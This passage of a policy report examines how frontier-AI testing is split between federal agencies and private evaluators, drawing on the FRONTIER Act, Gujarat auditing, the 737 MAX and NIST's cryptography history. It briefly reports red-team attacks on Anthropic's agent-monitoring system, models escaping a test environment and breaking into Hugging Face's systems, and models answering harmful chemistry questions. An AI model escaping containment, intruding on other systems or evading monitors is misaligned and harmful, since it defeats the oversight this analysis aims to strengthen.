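A second tester does the most damage if developers can choose which body tests them. In the $20 million example, two bodies find 83 per cent of flaws because both examine every model. If a developer needs to go to only one, that body finds 58 per cent, which is worse than the 69 per cent a single body would find if there were no second. The figure falls further if one body is weaker and developers choose it. Freeman and Rossi cite accounts of the 2008 financial crisis in which financial institutions turned to sympathetic regulators to counteract a more aggressive one.

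Biber explains that the rules matter because an interest group that wants to stop something has to win over only one agency if that agency holds a veto, but must win over both if either can act alone. Two testers that can each publish a warning are similarly harder to silence than one, but if they compete for a developer's custom, the developer can more easily play them off against each other. The danger of developers shopping around is limited for now because the NSA's process covers only hacking and neither tester can grant or refuse a licence.

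### What nobody has measured

No published study provides the numbers needed to decide when a second AI tester is worth the money. Nobody has measured how often two federal testers miss the same flaws, or what share of flaws a good method can detect. The rate of false alarms, the fixed cost of a new federal testing body, and the full cost to a developer of a second test are also unknown. Ting's theory predicts that agencies may put in less effort when another agency is also testing, but nobody has checked whether AI testers do.

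If the fixed cost were $2 million instead of $4 million, two independent bodies would outperform one above about $9.3 million instead of $14.2 million. Better methods would make a second body less useful. If each body could detect 90 per cent of flaws instead of 70, the gain from adding a second at $20 million would shrink from 13 percentage points to under 5. A government with poor tests therefore has more reason to add a second tester than one with good tests, provided the second tester doesn't miss the same flaws.

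Agencies could estimate how many flaws testers have missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. The first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The second team therefore found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 20 are 40 per cent of the total, so there are about 50. The teams have found 38 different flaws, so both have missed about 12.

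The estimate will be too low if the teams have the same blind spots, since a flaw that neither can see won't appear on either list. To find out how many such flaws there are, someone would have to plant flaws in a model and see which ones both teams miss.

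## How testing is divided between government and private evaluators

Companies and non-profits as well as federal agencies already test frontier models, and Congress and several states want to give some of these private testers an official role. Private testing means the government doesn't have to hire specialists it can barely afford. But an AI company usually decides who may test its model, and often pays them.

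### Who tests now, and on whose terms

Developers do the first tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran the chemists' trial of Mythos 5 and decided what to publish about it. A developer knows its model best and can start testing long before anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

Developers also invite outsiders to test their models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has long refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Other evaluators charge a fee. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms whether or not it pays. They cite reports of developers withholding details about their models and giving evaluators very little time. Kalkar, Chowdhury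 and their colleagues belong to organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, a connection for sending a model questions and reading its answers. That can show what the model does when someone asks, but not whether the developer's staff would notice a model misbehaving on the company's own computers. An "embedded" evaluator works inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two early attempts:

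- In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.
- In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They were investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

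In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that by October there were already tensions over what the evaluators could publish.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. These terms are sensible, but no federal law requires developers to accept them.

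### CAISI's private partners

CAISI also uses outside evaluators. In February 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, it chose Scale AI as the first one authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. Scale AI said the plan was for the government to create benchmarks and for independent bodies to run the tests. Developers could then choose whether to share their results with the institute.

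The first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later, and the division of work was somewhat different. The government chose chemistry as the subject and its specialists advised on the scope and question types, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But Scale led the work and ran the benchmark on more than 30 models.

Each of DualChem's 600 questions could be used for honest research or to cause harm. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports that the models tested answered about half correctly on average, and the best about 67 per cent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent alone and 48 per cent with a model's help. The models often identified a question's possible harmful use but still answered it. Scale withholds the test data, as NIST does on its own testing platform.

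CAISI doesn't pay Scale for this work, which is covered by a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under the rules in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), the agency can contribute staff, equipment and buildings but can't give its partner money, although the partner can fund NIST. CAISI therefore got a chemistry benchmark by contributing little more than its experts' time, which matters because its budget is so small. However, a company in this arrangement will build only the tests it has its own reasons to build.

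Scale's reasons are partly commercial, since it sells testing services to governments and companies. Its ownership is a bigger concern, because Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025. There is no evidence that this affected DualChem, but Meta's competitors might hesitate to give Scale an unreleased model.

CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software, concerns access to confidential test questions and models. A tester may not want a developer to see its questions, and the developer may not want to hand over its model. Software of the kind OpenMined makes lets them run the test without either side getting a copy of the other's material. Both sides agree in advance on the code that will run and what it may output, such as a single score.

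NIST's March *Announcement* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI. It mentions national security as one reason for keeping material confidential, so the method might eventually help agencies share tests whose contents they can't disclose to each other. For now the work is a research project, and NIST hasn't announced any test of a frontier model under the agreement.

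| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Invited evaluators | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The developer | Depends on the agreement, which may restrict the evaluator |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The developer | Still in dispute |
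| Scale's DualChem | Scale, with help from government experts | No special access announced | Scale published its results |
| CAISI and OpenMined | Each partner, though OpenMined may fund NIST | Whoever owns the model or data | The partners, within NIST's rules |

Those rules let NIST protect the results of joint research for up to a year. In extraordinary cases, NIST can withhold its research for up to five years if it decides this is in the public interest.

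### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

A bill in Congress would turn some of this voluntary testing into a legal duty. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
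| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO (independent verification organization) for continuing assessment |

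Under the revenue test, a start-up that spent $12 billion on AI over three years but earned only $1 billion would not need an IVO, however dangerous its model. Under the bill, the Commerce Department must also consider advances in efficiency when it reviews the computing threshold, but it can only raise the threshold. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some of those models will fall outside the law, and Commerce will be unable to lower the threshold to cover them.

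A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. (An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, gave licensing to CAISI.) An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check repairs, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

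Each very large developer would then hire a licensed IVO of its choice. The deadline is a year after Commerce licenses the first IVO that has room for a client, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Since the rules alone could take six months, a company might not need an IVO until more than 18 months after the bill became law.

The IVO would examine the developer as well as its models. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would judge the developer's risk plan, management, monitoring and repairs. The bill also covers models the developer uses only internally, which an outside tester with API access would never see. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

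That question is an odd one for a private firm to answer. A laboratory can measure how often a jailbreak works, but deciding how much medical or economic benefit would justify a given risk of mass death is a political judgement. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVO findings should be evidence for regulators and courts, "not verdicts", but the bill's standard comes close to requiring a verdict.

IVOs would report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. This prevents the developer from negotiating over the wording before officials see it. A timetable follows:

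1. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
2. Within another seven days the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends Commerce a response with that opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Leading companies release a new model about every two months, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so three could come out between regular reports. To address this, the bill requires a supplementary report within seven days if the IVO concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds. The bill doesn't require an IVO's approval before a release or directly oblige a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, though Commerce's rules could make some corrections mandatory.

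The government would keep the power to suspend or restrict a model. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then issue an order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the limit at 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the secretary could renew only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

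This would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Mythos and Fable and offered no details. Under the bill, officials imposing such a restriction would have to state their reasons and say what would end it. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, it would have to apply them before making the finding for a final order. The government would therefore still need people who know how to test a model.

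Commerce would also license IVOs and revoke their licenses, see unredacted reports on request, settle disputes over redactions and order extra assessments. GAO would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent. This work would require staff, and J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the earlier draft that without federal workers "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The industry group NetChoice worried instead that audits would put trade secrets at risk.

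The bill would create some duplication of its own. The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its risk plan, and the IVO checks whether the plan is good enough. But the developer's response to Commerce must also include the IVO's view on whether the developer follows it. A very large developer would then pay two firms to check whether it follows its plan, unless it could hire one firm for both jobs.

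### Three state laws

California, Connecticut and Illinois all passed laws in 2026 that give private evaluators an official role. Kalkar and colleagues compare them, and the main differences are these:

| | California (SB 813) | Connecticut (HB 5222) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer use an evaluator? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 if it is a large frontier developer |
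| Who approves evaluators? | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs in a pilot | Nobody named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| What do they check? | Safety and risk, mainly of models | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | Compliance with the law's rules on catastrophic risk |
| Why would a company take part? | Customers or the public may trust it more | Verification can support its case in a civil lawsuit | The law requires it |

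California also passed a separate law, AB 1405, under which AI auditors must register with the state by 2029.

A developer could have a Californian IVO, an Illinois auditor and a federal IVO all reviewing the same risk plan. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this duplication by stopping states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of its targets. The voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut would probably survive, because they impose no duty on developers. A firm approved by California would still need a federal licence, since the bill doesn't require Commerce to accept a state's approval.

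### Which tasks need the government

Some of the expertise behind national security testing exists only in government, but private evaluators have some of it too. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring without government help, and Scale's chemists wrote difficult chemistry questions. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe this expertise as "uniquely held" by CAISI, its British counterpart and the agencies they work with.

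The case for government testing is strongest for classified threats, because only an agency can decide which secrets go into a test and who may see them. Private contractors can still run the test, since many have clearances and secure buildings, but the government must supply the information and own the result.

Legal powers can't go to a private evaluator. An independent verification organization (IVO) may recommend a repair or report a danger, but a public official who answers to the courts should decide whether to fine a company or suspend its model.

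It is less clear who should accredit evaluators. Someone other than the evaluators and their clients has to decide which evaluators are competent. Kalkar and colleagues point out that this body need not be a government agency, and give the example of ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. If the law requires developers to use an approved evaluator, the government has to be involved, but it could recognise a private accreditor and supervise it instead of inspecting every IVO itself.

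It also makes sense for the government to test models when nobody else will pay for the testing. A Chinese company has no reason to commission an American study of its model's censorship or security flaws, so CAISI's work on DeepSeek would be hard to replace with private audits.

Private evaluators can do most of the rest, including building unclassified benchmarks, attacking safeguards and running trials with volunteers. They may be better placed than CAISI to study how a product works in a hospital or a school, because that takes many small teams who know those places. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, IVOs would assess only catastrophic risks, a focus that Kalkar and colleagues criticise for neglecting the organisations that buy AI.

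### Research centres as a check on the NSA

Federally funded research and development centres fall between government and private evaluators. The government pays some non-profits and universities to run these centres, which do technical work for a sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department use some of them to check the NSA's classified process.

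According to one proposal, the NSA helps set the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and then decides which models have crossed it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. The proposal names four organizations that could do so: MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

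These centres would be independent of the industry but much less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would then be judging the agency that funds it. The other three also work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be a better choice, though even they might hesitate to embarrass their main customer.

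The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and resources but calls this manageable, without giving a figure. IFP estimates that a CAISI technical employee costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, a research centre that assigned six people full time would spend $2.1 million a year. That is a fifth of what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, although the money would presumably come from the much larger defence budget.

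Delay could be the bigger problem. The government has at most 30 days with a model, and a ten-day review of each result would take up a third of that time. The centre could save time by reviewing the NSA's benchmark and threshold once or twice a year and then rechecking only a sample of decisions. This would hardly affect developers, and the centre could still detect a test that measures the wrong thing.

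### What happened when factories chose their auditors

The usual objection to private testing is that an evaluator who wants more work won't upset the client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could take risky ones from one agency to another until they got a top rating. But the crisis had many causes, so it can't show how much difference this payment system made.

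A trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, gives much better evidence. The state required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The factory picked the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 of them for a different system. Over two years they made four changes for that group:

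- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of the factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors had therefore wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 factories. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit.

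Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

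The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Even so, it is a useful measure for the FRONTIER Act, which includes only some of them:

| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None, as the developer chooses among licensed IVOs |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | None, though Commerce must write rules on conflicts of interest |
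| Repeat measurements | Commerce may order a new assessment to reproduce or validate findings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None, but an IVO can lose its licence if models it verified prove inadequately safe |

The threat of losing its licence could strongly deter an IVO from careless work, since it would lose all its clients for this work too. But the threat depends on someone discovering its mistakes, and a catastrophic risk may stay hidden for years. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over such disasters, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without that protection, because one claim could bankrupt them, but it also gives them less reason to avoid careless reports.

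Congress could copy the Gujarat payment system fairly cheaply. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose the IVO and pay it for completed work whatever the result. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. By the earlier estimate, testing five developers would cost $8.2 million a year, or about $1.6 million each. That is about 0.05 per cent of what a company in the bill's top tier spends on AI development, which averages at least $3.3 billion a year. An IVO's wider review would cost more, but cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

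The comparison with factories has limits. A technician can repeat a smoke measurement and get a number that everyone accepts, but two competent AI testers may disagree about what a model can do. Random assignment works best with a large pool of auditors, and there are few AI evaluators. Many of them share friends, former employers and opinions with the developers' staff, and a central fund wouldn't change that. Repeat checks look easier to apply to AI. CAISI could attack a random sample of the safeguards that IVOs report as holding, then publish how often each IVO was right.

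### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows a different danger, that the government may delegate so much work that it can no longer judge the results. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work, and Boeing employees did much of this work at the company, acting for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

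The House transportation committee's final report (2020), *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, shows how information failed to reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed not presenting MCAS to outsiders as a new function, since that might mean more certification work and pilot training, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the employees in that role who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

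An IVO would be more independent than these employees, because it would be a separate firm with other clients. The closer parallel to their role in AI is a government relying on a developer's own safety report. Embedded evaluators fall somewhere in between, because they work for someone else but depend on the developer for access and work among its staff.

The crashes don't prove that delegation is always a mistake. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual company representatives, banned interference with their work, and limited the delegation of new safety-critical features that the agency hadn't yet examined.

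That last rule would be harder to follow in AI, where a new model may have abilities that nobody has tested before. CAISI could leave repeat tests of familiar dangers to IVOs and test new ones itself, but it would need its own experienced testers to recognise which dangers were new.

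## How computer security testing was divided between NIST, the NSA and private laboratories

NIST and the NSA shared the work of securing civilian computers for decades before either tested an AI model. NIST wrote public encryption standards with advice from the NSA, even though the NSA also breaks codes. This is the closest precedent for today's division of AI testing because it involved the same agencies and much of the same work.

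The NSA's advice both strengthened and weakened the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST adopted in the 1970s, when it was still the National Bureau of Standards. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, described the episode in an appendix to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The NSA suggested improvements to the "S-boxes", the tables DES uses to scramble data. It also argued for a shorter secret key, and the key shrank from the proposed 64 bits to 56.

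Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a machine that could try every 56-bit key in one day would have needed 256 days to try every 64-bit key. Felten knew of no technical reason for shortening the key, since the longer one would have been just as fast. He thought NIST should have been sceptical. NIST has no written record of how the decision was made.

### The 1987 law and the 1989 memorandum

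In 1984, a Reagan administration directive made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems and left out the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, according to an internal memo quoted in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a web page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

Congress undid this three years later. The *Computer Security Act of 1987* gave the Bureau, which became NIST in 1988, responsibility for standards and guidelines for federal computer systems. The act covered sensitive but unclassified information and required NIST to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. The president could overrule a standard, but couldn't delegate that power and had to notify two committees of Congress.

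In March 1989 the heads of the two agencies signed a memorandum on how to carry out the law, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported. It brought the NSA back in:

- A working group of six, half of them chosen by the NSA, would review new security techniques before the public saw them.
- If the agencies couldn't settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could go on to the president. Work on the disputed matter would stop in the meantime.
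- NIST would accept the NSA's security ratings of certain computer systems without evaluating them again.

Reciprocity would have saved money, and the agencies also promised to avoid duplicate effort. But Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that NIST might give up its own evaluations and defer to the NSA's standards. He thought the agencies' memorandum gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended.

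NIST replied that the working group would review only plans for new research and could not approve standards. Socolar said that even under that interpretation, the NSA could delay a project that NIST wanted. A revised memorandum in 2010 kept the early review but no longer froze disputed work. Felten thought the revision fit the law better.

### The random-number standard

In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random-looking numbers that computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can break most of the encryption that depends on them. The standard included four methods, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

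In a simplified version of the method, the generator holds a secret number *s* and uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. It produces its output from *s* × *Q* and its next secret number from *s* × *P*. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q* can multiply the output point by *d* to get *d* × *s* × *Q*, which equals *s* × *P*. From this they can calculate the generator's next secret number and all its later output.

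If someone picks *P* and *Q* at random, nobody can feasibly work out *d*. But the NSA supplied the points, so it could have chosen *d* first and calculated *P* from it.

Researchers noticed this possibility in 2005. In 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased, a serious fault in a random-number generator. NIST could have corrected the bias by discarding more of each output. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. The correction would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because an attacker has to guess the discarded bits, and each additional discarded bit doubles the number of guesses.

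NIST's staff later told the reviewers that they had left the method alone because the Defense Department was already using it and they thought a trapdoor unlikely. They had also concentrated on methods built from the cryptography they knew best, which did not include elliptic curves. Of the two agencies that worked on the standard, only NIST had no conflict of interest, but it seems to have checked this part less than the other agency did.

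The testing programme then made matters worse, because a product had to include the original points to pass validation, even though NIST had published a way for companies to generate their own. Between July 2008 and March 2014, NIST issued 73 validation certificates for products with the method, according to cr.yp.to, a cryptographer's blog (2014). The laboratories that tested those products checked whether they followed the standard, while others were responsible for judging whether the standard was safe.

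In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2014 it removed the method from its draft revised standard, as NIST (2014) reported to its advisers. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a trapdoor, but believed NIST had acted in good faith.

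Felten argued that this trapdoor would have exposed users to other attackers as well as the NSA, unlike a trapdoor that only the NSA could use, which some officials might defend. The cr.yp.to blog describes the secret as a 78-digit number, which a spy or a careless contractor could take out of the building.

### The outside review

Seven outside experts, including Felten, examined NIST's process in 2014. One NIST employee admitted to them that the agency had asked whether it thought the method had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to adopt a method that could have one.

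NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology drew on the experts' reports and urged NIST to hire more specialists and consult outside researchers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The committee didn't propose excluding the NSA, which the law still required NIST to consult along with other agencies, partly to avoid conflicting standards, as NIST noted at the time. The NSA's advice was also valuable, as it had helped NIST repair an early version of another widely used standard, the Secure Hash Algorithm.

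The committee also favoured open competitions, in which outsiders try to break proposed designs before NIST adopts one. The benefit was clear in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken two test keys for HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, in a few hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that another team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. No deployed system was affected, because HAWK was still a candidate. Dual_EC_DRBG also had critics before NIST adopted it, but NIST was not required to answer them.

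NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments after the review, but it is harder to keep expert staff than to keep a procedure in place. The Information Technology Laboratory, which does NIST's encryption work, lost about 89 employees in the year to early 2026 and had 289 remaining, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of cryptographers among those who left.

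### Private laboratories test, the government validates

Since 1995 NIST has run a programme that checks cryptographic modules, the chips or software that do a product's encryption. Private laboratories do the testing. Canada's cyber security centre is NIST's partner in the programme, so the two governments share one set of results.

NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps:

1. The company hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against a detailed list of requirements derived from the federal standard.
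2. The laboratory sends the government its results and a signed recommendation, and NIST collects a fee in some cases.
3. Government staff make a quick check for obvious problems, and the module then waits for a reviewer.
4. The reviewers send questions to the laboratory, which may have to run more tests.
5. When both sides have settled every question, the module gets a certificate.

The government makes the final decision without paying for the testing. But it needs staff to review modules, and modules have often spent far longer waiting for a reviewer than under review. One Amazon module was on the government's list for at least 377 days, of which it spent 329 waiting and 25 under review, according to the tracking site sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Sec-certs also found that an Intel module waited for 250 of its 341 days. Neither total includes the laboratory's testing before the module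 joined the list.

Jason Lawlor, who spoke about the programme at a software conference, estimated that it had only about 15 staff (Lawlor (2025) called this his "best estimate"). The queue has nevertheless become shorter:

| Date | State of the queue |
|---|---|
| 2020 | A backlog of nearly two years |
| September 2025 | 236 modules with the government and 243 in laboratories |
| Early 2026 | A backlog of about six months; the last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average |
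| August 2026 | 217 modules with the government |
| November 23, 2026 | 183 modules with the government |

The November figure comes from NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), and the August one from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). By November, only 12 of the publicly listed modules were waiting for a reviewer. Eight had waited less than a month, and the other four had been waiting since 2025, perhaps for a special reason such as an unpaid fee. About 70 modules were under review, and about 50 were back with the laboratories, which had questions to answer. At least part of the delay had therefore moved from the government to the companies and their testers.

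In 2024, NIST tried to shorten the queue by issuing interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review and were valid for two years instead of five. The testing laboratory atsec wrote in its *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) that the queue was "much improved", but Lawlor said the measure hadn't significantly shortened waiting times. NIST is now trying automation (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) and eventually wants to finish validations in days.

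The plans to license IVOs for AI could lead to similar delays. Private testers would do most of the testing, but a small government office could still hold up the whole system if officials had to read every report before anything happened.

A backlog in one programme can also delay another. Certificates under the previous encryption standard moved to "historical" status in September 2026, while many replacements were still unfinished. Cloud companies that sell to the government are supposed to use validated encryption modules. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the government's cloud security programme, gave them three options and said it "cannot and will not" help them decide: switch to a validated module, keep the old one, or adopt the new one before it had a certificate. Companies that chose either of the last two had to record it as a security risk.

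### One approval for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the government's largest experiment in sharing security reviews. Before OMB created it in 2011, each agency vetted cloud services for itself. The GSA runs the program, whose motto is "do once, use many times".

Under the traditional process, a cloud company found an agency to sponsor it and hired an accredited private assessor. The sponsor reviewed the assessor's evidence and decided whether to accept the risk, and FedRAMP then checked the file. Other agencies could reuse the file, but each still had to sign its own authorization. A joint board of the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the GSA offered a second route until the board closed.

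Agencies reuse security approvals. The 24 largest agencies increased their authorizations from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). The total had grown by about another 60 per cent by April 2023. In fiscal year 2025, FedRAMP approved 144 services and counted 350 new cases in which an agency reused an existing approval. Almost half of the 24 agencies told GAO that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data.

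Sharing has never been complete, though. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies said they didn't always use FedRAMP, although OMB requires it. In GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), nine said they were using services that FedRAMP hadn't authorized. FedRAMP (2026) stopped publishing reuse figures in July 2026, so outsiders can no longer track reuse easily.

Nobody knows how much money FedRAMP has saved. Agencies and companies told GAO that one authorization cost anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted costs differently and OMB had never told them what to include. In January 2026, FedRAMP (2026) proposed that companies report what they pay for independent assessments, but this would not cover agencies' costs.

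Agencies also have a reason to let others go first, because the sponsor pays for the initial review and the rest can reuse it. An industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the services they used. Companies told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. The same could happen in AI testing if the first agency to test a chatbot had to pay for all of the work and later users got the results free. A central budget for shared tests would avoid the problem.

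FedRAMP (2025) described the programme as "operating in crisis" by late 2024. Final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. Only just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting, and the plan was to finish 50 in the coming year. For companies that still had to find a sponsor, the whole process would take two to three years if they found one.

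### How a doubtful approval spread

In March 2026, ProPublica reported on a case that showed the combined effects of delay and reuse. The Justice Department approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, in early 2020. FedRAMP began its own review that spring and asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft never supplied them in the detail the reviewers wanted.

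Agencies could use the service while the review continued, and it spread through the government and the defence industry for almost five years. In late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers wrote that they had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized the service, with a warning to agencies, largely because so many of them were already using it.

Microsoft hired and paid the private assessors, as the rules allowed. A former reviewer said two firms told FedRAMP in confidence that they couldn't get all the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, says it stands by its official assessment. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its main contact with the government blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams.

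ProPublica's account relies partly on unnamed former staff, and it doesn't show that anyone broke into GCC High because of the weak review. It does show how one agency's mistake can spread to others through a shared approval. Under the old system, other agencies' own reviews might have caught a flaw that the Justice Department missed, but FedRAMP gave those agencies a reason not to look. The programme's second check found the problem, but by then refusing the service would have disrupted much of the government.

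### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The GSA overhauled FedRAMP in March 2025 with a new process called 20x. Nextgov's *GSA launches FedRAMP revamp* (2025) reported that the plan abandoned earlier efforts to centralise authority and services in FedRAMP's office. Companies would show their security with automated evidence instead of long documents, and eventually wouldn't need a sponsor.

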